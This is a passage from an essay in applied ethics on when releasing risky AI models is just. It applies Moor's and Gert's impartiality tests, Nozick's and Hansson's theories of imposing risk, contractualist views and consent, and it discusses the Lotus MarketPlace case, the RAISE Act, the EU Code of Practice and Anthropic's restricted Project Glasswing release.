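Gert, in *How common morality relates to business and the professions*, calls the supposition in the second step "publicly allowing" a kind of act. One estimates what would happen if everyone knew that such acts were allowed, and compares this with what would happen if everyone knew that they were forbidden. Gert uses this procedure to decide when someone may break a moral rule, such as the rule against killing or the rule against deceiving, and Moor extends it to policies. For Gert, these rules also cover acts that significantly increase the probability of harm. A risky release would therefore need a justification even if it hurt nobody.

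In Gert's view, people act arrogantly when they break a rule but would not want everyone to know that they may break it too. But being willing to let others break the rule does not make a policy just. A reckless developer might be happy for every other company to release dangerous models too. It would not be acting arrogantly, but its policy would still be unjust if no rational person could accept it without knowing who would gain and who would suffer.

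Moor's simplest example is a company that knowingly and secretly puts defective chips into its products. More generally, its policy allows people to deceive buyers about goods that could seriously harm them. Everybody, including the company's managers, buys things, so no rational person would want everyone to follow this policy.

In another example, a homeowner monitors an intruder electronically and reports him to the police. This harms the intruder, but it falls under a general policy that people may, within limits, harm those who are unjustly harming them. A rational, impartial person could accept that policy, because nobody who follows it will harm you unless you harm them first.

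Moor also uses the test to judge exceptions. Suppose an airline lets computers fly its planes, and its customers rely on it to be punctual. It then discovers a software fault that may endanger passengers. Moor thinks the airline should have human pilots take over the planes in the air, and should ground the others until it has fixed the fault. The delays harm passengers, but any rational, impartial person would accept them to avoid a significant risk of death. The airline can also announce the exception in advance. A developer that withdraws a hosted model after finding a dangerous flaw would be following much the same policy.

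### Gert's blindfold and Rawls's veil

Gert calls his view of impartiality "the blindfold of justice", because the person who wears it does not know who will benefit or suffer from a choice. It resembles John Rawls's veil of ignorance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, the people behind the veil know nothing about their personal characteristics or social and historical circumstances, and jointly agree on principles of social and political justice. In Moor's theory, people use the blindfold to judge particular policies, such as how one company sells its products.

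For Moor, the most important difference is that people who wear the blindfold may still weigh benefits and harms differently. Suppose a policy would save 1,000 lives a year but take some privacy from 10 million people. One person thinks a life matters as much as 20,000 such losses of privacy. To her, the lives saved matter as much as 20 million losses, so she accepts the policy. Another person thinks a life matters as much as 5,000 losses, which makes the lives saved equal to only 5 million, so he rejects it. Neither knows who will lose privacy and who will be saved, so self-interest doesn't explain their disagreement. Moor says Rawls's account doesn't allow for such disagreements.

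Gert gives speed limits as a real example. A lower limit certainly takes a small freedom from millions of drivers, in return for a probability that fewer people will die. He thinks rational, impartial people can disagree about this indefinitely, because they rank harms, and probabilities of harm, differently. They may also hold different, unverifiable beliefs about how people would behave if they knew that a kind of act was permissible. Disputes about releasing AI models often involve both kinds of disagreement. For example, two people might agree on how bad a catastrophe would be, but not on how many developers would abuse a general permission to take risks.

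It also matters toward whom a person is impartial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* quotes a formal definition by Gert, under which people are impartial toward a group, in some respect, if their actions in that respect are not influenced by which of its members gain or lose. A company that treats all its customers alike is impartial toward them, but it may still ignore others whom its product could harm. Gert accepts that people disagree about whether morality protects animals and foetuses impartially, or at all. Similar disagreement about people who do not exist yet would affect the test, just as it affects how long it is best to wait in Bostrom's models.

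### Choosing among the policies that remain

Moor expects the test to sort policies into three classes: those that every rational, impartial person would regard as unjust, those that every such person would regard as just, and those in dispute.

Moor's earlier article on reason and relativity contains a good illustration of the three classes, although he does not use them there. He compares six policies for a website. It could destroy files on a visitor's computer, steal information from it, leave a cookie (a small record of the visitor's preferences) secretly, leave one openly, leave nothing, or let the visitor choose. He thinks nobody could defend the first two ethically. He ranks giving visitors a choice above leaving nothing, but says others might disagree because visitors could misunderstand what they are accepting. Such disagreement doesn't make every policy acceptable. Moor calls inferring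 that any option is acceptable because many are the "Many/Any Fallacy". For example, a travel agent can send someone from Boston to Madrid by many routes, but not through the centre of the Earth.

Once we have excluded the unjust policies, we can compare the others by their consequences, but Moor does not require us to choose the best one. Suppose three just policies for releasing a model have net benefits of 100, 95 and 20. An act consequentialist choosing among them would have to pick the first. Moor would also permit the second, but probably not the third, because he wants policies to be "as good as reasonably possible". He doesn't specify how good that is.

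Moor compares choosing a policy to setting a course at sea. Sailors have to avoid the reef, but reasonable sailors may disagree about which safe course is best, since one may want to arrive early and another to see a scenic island. They also have to adjust their course as winds and currents change, and Moor says policies for computing need similar adjustments. A developer that releases a model's weights openly can't make such adjustments to that model afterwards. This counts against open release when nobody can predict how people will use the model, though it doesn't make open release unjust.

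### The CDs with data on 120 million Americans

Moor's closest example to an AI release is a company that wants to sell a set of CDs with extensive personal information about the people of a country. Marketers would benefit enormously because they could target their advertisements. A conventional consequentialist would point out that the CDs invade people's privacy and make them less secure, such as by putting some at risk of losing their jobs or insurance if others misused the data.

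Moor still objects even if no such long-term harm will occur. If this company may sell its CDs, anyone may inflict similar harms and put people at similar risk whenever the good from doing so seems substantial. People are fallible, so some will be wrong about the good. Moor concludes that no rational, impartial person would be willing to take this risk.

The argument applies easily to AI. A developer may be right that releasing its dangerous model will do more good than harm, but developers who are wrong could use the same permission to release theirs, which brings back the unilateralist's curse.

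Moor had in mind a real product, Lotus MarketPlace: Households, which would have contained data on 120 million American consumers. The software company Lotus and the credit bureau Equifax cancelled it in January 1991. In their announcement, reposted by Forrette (1991) in *Press Release of Lotus Decision on Household Database*, they attributed the decision to public concern, misunderstanding of the product and the unexpected cost of fully addressing privacy. They also said that, as safeguards, they had planned to sell only to legitimate businesses, through a controlled process, and to let people remove their names. Moor's footnote lists incomes and buying habits among the data, but the companies said they had left out actual incomes and purchase histories.

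This proposal would have widened access to a capability that a few organisations already had. Equifax had rented about 120 million names from its credit files to about 225 direct mail marketers (Los Angeles Times, 1991). Lotus would have sold its discs for $695 (*Lotus and Equifax Dump Consumer Data Project*, Los Angeles Times, 1991), and argued that they would help small businesses that could not otherwise afford sophisticated direct marketing. The discs also shared a drawback with published weights, because removing a name from the database would not have removed it from copies already sold.

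Moor's verdict is convincing for the CDs he describes, but less so for the product that Lotus planned. A rational, impartial person might let vetted businesses buy limited data if people could opt out, especially if small firms would benefit. The head of Equifax said that, in a survey his company sponsored, people were willing to trade personal information for benefits they clearly understood. Equifax had an obvious interest in this finding, but it is some evidence that not everyone would reject such a policy. The verdict depends largely on whether the policy is "sell personal data when the good seems substantial" or "sell limited data to approved buyers, with the right to opt out".

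### How the description can decide the result

Van den Hoven's *The use of normative theories in computer ethics* discusses the problem of relevant description. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe observed that a single act falls under many possible principles. Onora O'Neill asks whether we should judge an act as the agent intends it, as other people see it, or under a description that nobody has noticed.

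Van den Hoven uses Gert's example of someone who illegally copies software for a friend. We could describe this as "helping a friend", "illegally copying a software program" or "violating a morally acceptable law to gain some benefit". Gert uses the third description and concludes that no impartial, rational person would publicly allow the act. Moor reaches the same verdict about copying a program for a poor graduate student who could never have bought it. He argues that if people may break this law to benefit a friend, they may break other laws for similar reasons.

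But that is a very broad description of what the student's friend did. A narrower policy of copying software only for people who could never afford it would cost software makers little if everyone followed it honestly. Many people would probably exaggerate their poverty, so the policy might still fail, but for a different and weaker reason. *Bernard Gert's 'Morality' and Its Application to Computer Ethics* (2002) considers and rejects several objections to Gert's argument about copying.

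Now take the policy "release a dangerous model whenever its developer expects net benefit". A single release under this policy could fit any of these descriptions:

| What everyone may do | Likely result of the test |
|---|---|
| Offer people a useful product that carries some risk | Just to all, since it covers cars and medicines |
| Expose others to a serious risk of death whenever one expects the benefits to be greater | Unjust to all |
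| Release a dangerous model from one's own servers if independent evaluators expect net benefit, and withdraw it if they turn out to be wrong | Disputed |
| Do the same, but only in an emergency such as a pandemic, when no safer option would save nearly as many lives | Perhaps just to all |
| Release this company's model on 3 March | None, since nobody else could follow it |

The second description is almost what Moor says about the CDs, except that the harm is death instead of lost privacy. The others show that a developer free to choose the description could get nearly any verdict it wanted.

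Gert limits that freedom with ten questions. They concern the rule someone is breaking, the harms the act causes, avoids and prevents, the beliefs and desires of the people it harms, any special duties toward them, and the goods it produces. The rest are whether the act prevents or punishes a rule violation, whether there are morally better alternatives, whether the agent acts intentionally or only knowingly, and whether there is an emergency. Two acts are of the same kind only if all ten answers are the same.

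The questions rule out the first description in the table because it leaves out how serious the harm is, and the last because a company's name and a date don't answer any of the questions. The question about alternatives is especially useful because a public release that is the only way to save those lives is a different kind of act from one made when vetted access would save nearly as many.

Replacing "expects net benefit" with "produces net benefit" would not make the policy safer. Developers can act only on what they believe, so if everyone knew that beneficial releases were permissible, the same developers would still release systems they wrongly believed to be beneficial.

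"Release whenever you expect net benefit" therefore fails as a general policy, because it permits even the worst cases it covers. Some of the individual releases may still be acceptable under a narrower policy. A developer that wants to rely on such a policy would have to state it in advance and accept that its competitors may use it too.

Gert's questions don't help with features that nobody has noticed. Brey (2000), in *Method in Computer Ethics*, argues that Moor's approach mostly concerns problems that people already recognise, although many computer systems appear morally neutral when they are not. Brey is criticising Moor's general method rather than the impartiality test, but the point applies to both. A developer whose tests have missed a dangerous capability will describe the release as harmless, and everyone will accept the policy.

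Brey proposes that computer scientists, social scientists and philosophers examine a system together before anyone applies a detailed moral theory to it. For an AI model, this would make independent evaluation part of the first step of Moor's test, because nobody can know which policy they are judging without it.

### Is this rule consequentialism again?

There seems to be no published criticism specifically of just consequentialism, but some objections are easy to construct. One is that its test of justice is itself about consequences. Moor says that in his examples he describes a policy in general terms and then asks what would happen if people could publicly follow it. A rule consequentialist who cares about publicity does nearly the same. Van den Hoven calls Gert's notion of impartiality deontological, which seems slightly overstated, because the procedure compares the consequences of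 two states of public knowledge.

Hooker, in *When Is Impartiality Morally Appropriate?*, distinguishes between applying rules impartially, letting impartial benevolence guide each decision directly, and assessing the rules themselves impartially. Moor and rule consequentialists both do the last. Hooker compares whole codes of rules by the well-being they are expected to produce, while Moor takes one policy at a time and considers whether rational, impartial people, who may weigh harms differently, could accept it.

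In the example of 1,000 lives and 10 million losses of privacy, a rule consequentialist has to decide how many losses of privacy are as bad as a death. The policy is beneficial if the answer is 20,000 and harmful if it is 5,000. Moor can leave the question open and call the policy disputed. He also permits a just policy that is very good but not the best, whereas Hooker's theory forbids whatever the best code forbids.

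The two theories therefore differ mainly where people disagree about values or where several policies are nearly as good as one another. Both condemn the defective chips, for almost the same reason. They also face a similar difficulty with exceptions. Critics object that rule consequentialism collapses into act consequentialism, and Moor's theory is open to a similar objection because people are tempted to describe policies ever more narrowly. The reply that people would misuse the exceptions applies to both theories.

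### Does injustice defeat itself?

Moor claims that unjust policies will undermine their own benefits in the long run, however large those benefits are. If he is right, a consequentialist who looks far enough ahead will reject every unjust policy anyway, so the justice constraint seems redundant. If he is wrong, the constraint sometimes requires us to give up benefits that would have lasted.

The later history of consumer data gives his claim only mixed support. By 2000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *For Sale*, companies including Experian and InfoUSA were selling lists online that covered up to 120 million American households, with details such as estimated income, marital status and buying habits. One dollar could buy a description of one person in Redondo Beach, including their age, income range and fondness for pets. Lotus's decision had not stopped the trade, as proponents of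 the replaceability argument would have predicted.

Some of the feared harm did occur. In the 1990s, a data company called Metromail had prisoners type consumer surveys into its database, and one of them, a convicted rapist, used what he read to send a woman a threatening letter. The FTC (2000), the American consumer protection agency, later held that the credit bureau Trans Union had broken the law by selling credit reports to marketers. But other marketing lists remained on sale, and were presumably still useful to their buyers. A defender of Moor could answer that nine years is not the long run, but no evidence could count against the claim unless someone says how long the long run is.

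Moor objects to releasing the CDs even on the assumption that doing so causes no long-term harm, because others would follow the same policy. The constraint of justice therefore adds something to an assessment of the consequences of a single release. It adds less to an assessment that already includes the effects of general adoption, because those effects include what others do with the same permission.

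A more practical defence is that nobody can fully count the long-run consequences of a release beforehand. A company can easily list next year's benefits, but it may take decades for people to lose trust or for others to copy a bad example. Ruling out unjust policies at the start keeps the more visible benefits from dominating the decision. This is a good reason for a developer to use the constraint as a decision procedure, even if justice matters only for its consequences. Moor seems to want more than this, since he rejects the idea that good ends can justify unjust means and wants policies to be "above all just".

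### Policies that only some people reject

The theory is clear about policies that everyone would accept or reject, but not about disputed ones. Moor says our policies should not be among those that every rational, impartial person would regard as unjust, which suggests that disputed policies are acceptable. But he also says we should choose from the policies that "are just", which suggests that disputed policies may not be acceptable.

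On the permissive reading, the constraint may be too weak. A policy would pass if one rational, impartial person with unusual priorities accepted it, even if everybody else considered it unjust. For example, someone who cares about medical progress far more than most people do might accept a very dangerous release without being irrational or biased. If there is always such a person, the constraint excludes almost nothing.

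The strict reading has the opposite problem, because one unusually cautious person could block a policy. Withholding a model that could save many lives is also a policy, and some rational, impartial people would presumably consider it unjust. If people dispute both releasing and withholding, the strict reading rules out both, which might leave a developer with no options.

The permissive reading better fits Moor's comparison with sailing, in which sailors must avoid the reef but may disagree about the remaining courses. It is also more demanding than it looks. The people in the test don't know whether they will gain, so a company's enthusiasm for its own product doesn't count in the product's favour. They also have to accept the policy for everyone, including careless developers. It is much harder to find a rational person who would accept "anyone may release a dangerous model when they expect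 net benefit" than one who would accept a particular release by a company they trust.

Better evidence may also resolve some disputes. Moor points out that people who seem to disagree about values often disagree about facts, such as whether losing information does more damage than having it stolen. Tests of an AI model could settle some factual questions, but probably not how likely a catastrophe is or how much risk is worth taking for a given benefit.

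Gert says that unresolved disagreements about important social issues pass to the political and legal system. He doesn't think a vote can make an unjust policy acceptable, because a majority can vote to take away a minority's freedom without justification. But he considers voting an acceptable way, and perhaps the best, to choose between policies that are already morally acceptable. If the competing policies on a disputed release are all morally acceptable, the developer is not the obvious one to choose between them.

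## Whether imposing a risk without consent is unjust

Moor's constraint forbids unjustified harm, but a new AI model usually harms nobody on the day of its release. The release creates a risk of harm, often to people who cannot be identified in advance and may never use the model. Gert thinks an act needs a justification if it significantly raises the probability of harm. Many people would agree, but it is hard to explain why, or to say which justifications are good enough.

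### Does exposure to a risk wrong anyone?

Suppose a developer releases a model that, on the best available evidence, has a 1% chance of killing many people, and no one is harmed. It is not obvious what anyone could complain about afterwards.

People exposed to a risk without their consent might complain that it frightened them. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, finds fear an inadequate explanation of why imposing the risk is unjust. We would need some way to tell reasonable fears from unreasonable ones, and people often don't know that they are at risk. If fear were the whole problem, a developer could avoid wronging anyone by keeping its test results secret.

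Another possibility is that the risk is itself a harm. Steigleder attributes this view to Claire Finkelstein, who distinguishes "risk-harms" from "outcome-harms", and the opposite view to Stephen Perry. In an example much like one of Perry's, about a quarter of the men who breathe a certain toxin at work develop a severe lung disease. Perhaps only those men have a physical trait that makes the toxin dangerous to them, and it could never have hurt the others. If so, the 25% risk we assign to each man reflects our ignorance of who has the trait, and isn't something that happens to him in addition to falling ill or staying well.

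The same might be true of an AI model. Perhaps it either has a flaw that will lead to disaster or doesn't, and the 1% only reflects the testers' uncertainty. A developer whose release went well could then say that nobody was ever in danger.

This may show that a risk is not a harm, but it doesn't excuse the developer. Suppose a man loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty. Once the cylinder had stopped, the stranger was not going to die, and he felt no fear because he slept through it. The gunman has still wronged him. Perry also thinks imposing a risk can infringe someone's rights without harming them. In his view, people have an interest in not suffering harm, and a further interest in the security of that interest.

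An act consequentialist can condemn the gunman too, because pulling the trigger had bad expected consequences. The two approaches differ when the gamble brings large benefits to other people. If the stranger has a right, those benefits don't automatically justify putting him at risk.

### Every risk or none

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how large a risk must be to violate someone's rights. Both of the simple answers are bad. If every risk violates a right, nobody may drive a car, because each driver slightly raises the chance that a pedestrian will die, and nobody may release even a spelling checker. If no risk violates a right, a company may endanger everyone on Earth and violate their rights only if the harm occurs, when there may be no survivors to complain.

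Nozick considers setting a threshold, so that an act violates a person's rights if the expected harm to that person reaches a fixed value. But the natural-rights tradition has no minimum for certain harms, since stealing even a penny violates someone's rights. If we value a life at $10 million, a one-in-a-billion chance of death has the same expected cost as losing a penny, so a theory that prohibits the theft seems to have little reason to permit the risk. Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, replies that a theory may treat a small chance of a large harm differently from a small but certain harm. He still thinks the comparison matters, because traditional theories of rights offer no principled way to draw a line for either.

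Small risks also add up. Nozick notes that many acts may each be too safe to worry anyone, yet frightening when taken together. Forbidding them all would be too strict, since some could go ahead without ill effect, but then someone has to choose which. He suggests that a society might allow railways and forbid compulsory Russian roulette with a very large number of chambers, even if both are equally dangerous to a passer-by, because railways are more valuable. This seems sensible, but it makes a person's rights depend partly on how much other people gain. It also requires a central authority to decide which activities are valuable enough, and Nozick's imagined stateless society has none. The AI industry has a similar problem when developers judge their releases one at a time.

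### Paying for the risk

Nozick lists three ways to treat a risky act:

1. Forbid it and punish anyone who does it, even if no harm results or the person pays for the harm.
2. Allow it if the person compensates everyone who actually suffers harm.
3. Allow it if the person compensates everyone who runs the risk, whether or not they suffer harm.

Paying only the victims works reasonably well for ordinary accidents but less well for fraud, because a victim may never find out which model the fraudster used. Nozick also points out that some injuries are beyond compensation, and that the person who caused the harm may be unable to pay. In the most important case, where an AI model kills everyone, nobody is left to pay or be paid, so a promise to compensate the victims costs the developer nothing.

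Paying everyone in advance avoids that problem. If each person would accept $10 for a one-in-a-million risk of death, a developer that imposed this risk on 8 billion people would owe $80 billion. At the same rate, a 1% risk would cost $100,000 per person, or $800 trillion in total, several times the world's annual output. The true price would probably be higher, because people tend to want more for each extra unit of risk when the total risk is large, and because they can't use the money if they die. These numbers are crude, but they show how payment can separate small risks from large ones without a threshold.

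Nozick adds that people who receive such payments could pool them, as insurance does, to compensate in full those who are harmed. This fails if everyone is harmed at once. He also distinguishes full compensation, which is just enough to make a person glad afterwards that the thing happened, from the price they would have agreed to beforehand. A developer that sends everyone $10 is guessing at the second amount, and it sends the same $10 to people who would have refused at any price.

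Nozick also thinks that if we forbid people to do something that only might have harmed others, we owe them compensation for the resulting disadvantage. A developer forbidden to release a model that was probably safe could use this principle to demand payment, although a rich company that loses one product may not be disadvantaged in the relevant sense.

In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, McCarthy takes it as clear that we need a person's consent to impose some risks on them but not others, and that, at least in some cases, we must compensate someone harmed by a risk we imposed. The difficulty is finding a theory of rights that explains which risks require consent.

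### Hansson's equitable system

Hansson starts from the claim that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by the actions of others, but that other considerations can sometimes override it. He then asks when they do, and reaches his answer by correcting a series of rules:

1. *You may expose a person to a risk if a greater benefit outweighs it, no matter who benefits.* This would allow a factory to endanger its neighbours for the sake of people elsewhere who get most of the profits.
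2. *You may do so only if she herself gets a greater benefit.* This would stop all traffic, because strangers' driving is no use to her.
3. *You may also do so if several people run the same risk under a system that benefits her more than it endangers her.* Now people can drive, because each lets the others do the same. But they still can't exchange different kinds of risk. One factory may endanger you to make a product that your distant cousin uses, while another endangers your cousin to make one that you use.
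4. *You may do so if the risk belongs to any social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.* This covers the two factories. It also covers a society in which one class lives in safety and another does all the dangerous work, as long as the workers are slightly better off than they would be outside society.
5. *You may do so if that system is also equitable.* The workers can now object that they don't get a fair share of the advantages.

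Hansson offers the last rule as a preliminary proposal. It resembles a theory that Nozick suggested in a footnote but did not provide, one for determining which risks are permissible without a probability cutoff. Under Hansson's rule, a fairly dangerous activity may be permissible because everyone shares in it, while a safer one may be wrong because some people only lose by it. A developer must also explain why it may put each particular person at risk, and it is not enough to argue that the risk is worth taking for the world as a whole.

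The rule first requires that the risk of publicly releasing an advanced model belong to a social system of risk-taking. Driving meets this condition because anyone who passes a test may drive, and the same traffic laws apply to everyone. But only a few companies can train the most advanced AI models, so a nurse can't expose those companies to a comparable risk in return. Hansson's factory example suggests that she doesn't need to, because people can exchange different risks. However, several companies that release whatever they like hardly form a system. A release comes closer to meeting the condition if common rules apply to all developers and someone has the power to stop a dangerous product.

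The system must also work to the advantage of the person at risk. Someone who gets better medical advice from the model and slightly more fraudulent email is probably better off. Someone who never uses AI, and whose hospital loses its records in a cyberattack carried out with the model, is probably worse off. The answer depends on how widely we define the system. Nearly any release passes if the system is modern technology as a whole, since almost everyone gains from that, but almost no release passes if the system is this one model, since somebody will almost always lose. This is the problem of relevant description again. Hansson says his rule needs further specification, and the most natural choice here seems to be the practice of releasing models with similar risks. Moor judges policies at roughly the same level of generality.

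A small risk of extinction could meet this condition. We saw that a one-in-a-million chance shortens the average person's life expectancy by about 21 minutes, and a useful model could easily make up for that. A 10% chance shortens it by about four years. If Bostrom is right about life extension, even that gamble might be to most people's advantage, so Hansson's rule doesn't forbid a gamble just because it is large. But it forbids any gamble that is bad for people who can't expect the longer life or don't want it, however much everyone else gains.

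Finally, the system must be equitable. A release that makes nobody worse off but gives nearly all the benefits to the developer and its richest customers may fail for the same reason as the society with two classes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), we can also require such a system to remove or compensate for inequalities from disease and disability. This is easier to arrange for a hosted model than for published weights.

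Unlike act consequentialism, Hansson's rule treats withholding a model differently from releasing one. If a developer withholds a model that would have cured a patient, the disease, not the developer, puts the patient at risk. The patient may have a claim to help, but not under the right that Hansson starts from.

### Prospects beforehand and losses afterwards

Hansson's rule leaves open whether a system works to someone's advantage if it gave her good prospects but then killed her. Contractualists have debated a similar question. According to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, we should act on principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To find them, we compare the strongest complaints that individuals would have, instead of adding up everyone's gains and losses.

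In a 2015 article on contractualism and social risk, Johann Frick defends the *ex ante* version of this idea, which judges a policy by each person's prospects beforehand. The *ex post* version judges it by the losses of those who end up harmed. The two can conflict, as in an example that Hansson uses for a different purpose, to criticise expected value. Gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only available repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying.

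Sending in the repairman leads to 0.9 expected deaths and letting the gas out leads to 10, so expected value favours sending him. On the *ex ante* view, he has by far the strongest complaint, because his risk is 900 times that of any neighbour, and the manager should let the gas out. On the *ex post* view, the repairman's complaint has no special priority, because a neighbour who dies loses as much as he would, and letting the gas out is 99.995% certain to kill at least one neighbour. Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to send him in order to avoid treating him unfairly. That position is reasonable, but acting on it leads to 9.1 more expected deaths.

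The disagreement also affects AI releases. Suppose a million people would each gain 30 days of healthy life from a model, and anyone it kills would lose 40 years, or 14,610 days. The expected number of deaths from the release is 100 in each of the following invented cases.

| Who runs the risk | Sum of expected value | *Ex ante* | *Ex post* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the million, independently, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying | Release | Release: everyone gains 28.5 days on average | Withhold: someone will almost certainly lose 14,610 days |
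| 10,000 other people, who gain nothing, each with a 1 in 100 chance of dying | Release | Withhold: each of them loses 146 days on average | Withhold: someone will almost certainly lose 14,610 days |
| The whole million together, with a 1 in 10,000 chance that they all die | Release | Release: everyone gains 28.5 days on average | Release: the complaint is worth only 1.5 days |

The last column multiplies a loss by the probability that at least one person will suffer it. Without some such discount, the *ex post* view would forbid anything that might kill someone, and even with it the view forbids many things that most people accept. A new motorway is almost certain to kill somebody eventually, and no single driver's saving of a few minutes a day matters as much as a life. The *ex ante* view handles motorways much better, because a motorway may well improve the prospects of each person who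 uses it.

The last row most resembles the risk of extinction from AI, and neither view objects to it. The *ex post* view even prefers a small chance of killing a million people to a near certainty of killing about a hundred, although the expected number of deaths is the same. Many people would want to be especially cautious about the larger disaster. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this kind of caution as common, and expected utility also disallows it. So contractualism gives some protection to minorities who bear a risk for everyone else, but it may give little against a gamble with good enough odds in which everyone has the same stake.

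The *ex ante* view also depends uncomfortably on what people know. Suppose that in the first row, a test could identify the hundred people the model will kill. Before the test, each of them expects to gain 28.5 days. After it, they expect to lose 40 years, and the release becomes unjustifiable, though the same people die either way. A developer would then have a reason not to run the test. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes to discount complaints by the objective risk instead of the risk given what we know. If the victims' fate is already settled, as it may be for the men who breathe the toxin, their complaints would presumably count in full even if nobody knew who they were. That removes the reason to avoid the test, but the developer can't apply this standard until it knows the objective risks.

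Compensation is a further problem for Frick's approach, which, according to *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, can't explain why the victims of a useful but risky practice should receive it. If a woman's prospects justified the release to her beforehand, it isn't clear what complaint she has left when the model harms her. A developer could still promise compensation from the start, as part of what makes the release acceptable to her, but then it has to be worth more to her than the other benefits she gives up for it.

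### Consent and the veto

We could avoid much of this problem by asking people for their consent. Häggström finds it plausible at first glance that Altman would act immorally by risking Häggström's life without first getting his informed consent. Similarly, a surgeon needs a patient's consent to operate, and can't overrule a refusal on the grounds that other people would benefit.

If releasing an AI system required everyone's consent, one person could stop it for all 8 billion people, whereas a patient who refuses an operation stops only her own. Hansson points out that if every risk required the consent of everyone exposed to it, you could prevent your neighbours from driving and they could prevent you from heating your house with coal, so people would constantly block each other. Häggström adds that the technological progress that has created so much wealth would have stopped.

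He also cites Hansson's view that anything less than a veto is not informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". A person who accepts a chatbot's terms of service can still stop using it, but she can't opt out of living in a world where other people use it to write computer viruses. Her neighbour faces the same risk without having accepted any terms. Vetted access doesn't solve this either, because the approved users may consent to risks to themselves, but not on behalf of everyone else.

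Some philosophers appeal instead to what people would agree to under ideal conditions, as Moor does in his impartiality test. Hansson doubts that hypothetical consent can settle questions of risk, because people who don't know their own position still need a rule for deciding under uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two well-known answers. John Rawls thought that people would choose the society in which the worst position is as good as possible. John Harsanyi assumed that they would know their chance of ending up in each position and would choose the society with the highest expected utility. People following Harsanyi's rule could accept a release with a tiny chance of disaster and large benefits, while people following Rawls's would consider only the worst position it might lead to. If everyone follows the same rule they will agree, but then, as Hansson says, the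 rule determines what they choose and the agreement adds little. Moor doesn't pick a rule, so a release of this kind may end up as a disputed policy.

Häggström concludes that the medical idea of informed consent doesn't suit engineering projects that affect a whole society, but he still thinks AI companies need democratic consent. He expects their plans to disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society even if all goes well, and going ahead without asking seems to him an injustice against all of us. Democratic consent would require elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters know a good deal about it. As of August 2025, he saw neither condition being met.

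Democratic consent is a more realistic demand than a universal veto, but it differs from individual consent. A voter on the losing side is exposed to the risk anyway, and Gert's point about unjust majorities applies here too. If an American company releases a model with some chance of killing everyone, an American election gives no say to people in other countries, who make up more than 90% of those at risk.

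Voters also can't decide on every new model, because there are too many. They could more easily decide on the rules for releasing them, including how much risk is acceptable and who checks it. Democratic consent would then fit Hansson's proposal rather well, because it would help to establish the social system that makes individual risks acceptable and give people a way to change that system if it proved unfair. A developer that acted before such rules existed could not claim that the public had agreed, although under Hansson's rule it might still show that the people at risk were better off.

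### Unreasonable and acceptable risk in law

New York came close to giving a legal answer. In June 2025, the state legislature passed the RAISE Act, a safety law for the most advanced AI models that prohibited large developers from deploying a model if this would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) summarises critical harm as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damages. The law did not define an unreasonable risk, but according to JD Supra, later regulations or court cases were likely to do so.

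Judges would therefore have faced much the same questions as philosophers. They could have called a risk unreasonable if it outweighed the benefits to society, which is the first of Hansson's rules, or if it was unfair to the people who bore it. A definition based on the number of deaths doesn't determine which test applies, because it specifies how bad the outcome must be but not how likely it must be or who must gain.

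The final version of the act no longer prohibits deployment, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It also drops a requirement for a yearly independent audit of whether the developer complies with the law. The governor signed the act on 19 December 2025, but Davis Polk reports that her approval was conditional on amendments that would bring it closer to California's law. She signed those amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

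The final law mostly requires developers to disclose information. They must publish a report before they deploy a model, and large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators took part. They must also publish their approach to setting thresholds for such risks. The original law would have required developers to put safeguards in place and not to deploy without them. A lawyer quoted in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* called those duties "fundamentally different" from a duty to describe risks. This seems right, because a company that honestly reported a large risk could have broken the original law by deploying anyway, while the amended law might require only the report. The reports could still help voters become as well informed as Häggström wants them to be.

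The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further in one respect. Signing is voluntary, but companies that accept its safety and security chapter agree to decide whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable, and to go ahead only if they are. They must set their criteria in advance, including measurable tiers of risk, justify them, and leave a safety margin for error. But the developer proposes and applies the criteria, so the Code itself doesn't specify how much risk people should have to accept.

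This follows the usual order of steps in risk management. In Ziosi and colleagues' account, an organisation first chooses criteria for how much risk is acceptable, then estimates the risk, compares it with the criteria, and reduces it until it meets them. The international safety guide they draw on defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. On that definition, two releases with equally likely and severe harms carry the same risk, even if the people in danger agreed to one and share its benefits but nobody asked them about the other. An organisation that cares about this difference would have to include it in its criteria.

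## Who gets access and who bears the risk

If a developer gives a dangerous model only to approved users, fewer people can misuse it. But if the model also protects whoever uses it, everyone else faces the remaining danger without that protection. Justice can therefore count against restricting a system as well as against releasing it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a useful case because it is unusually good at finding security flaws in software, which its users could either repair or exploit.

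### The first members of Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, announced that only selected organisations would get Mythos Preview. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to the machine.

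Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon, and some might release them carelessly. It wanted defenders to find and fix as many flaws as possible before then. It had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available, but hoped to release equally capable models once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

Eleven outside organisations joined as launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised these organisations up to $100 million in usage credits for the model, and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain.

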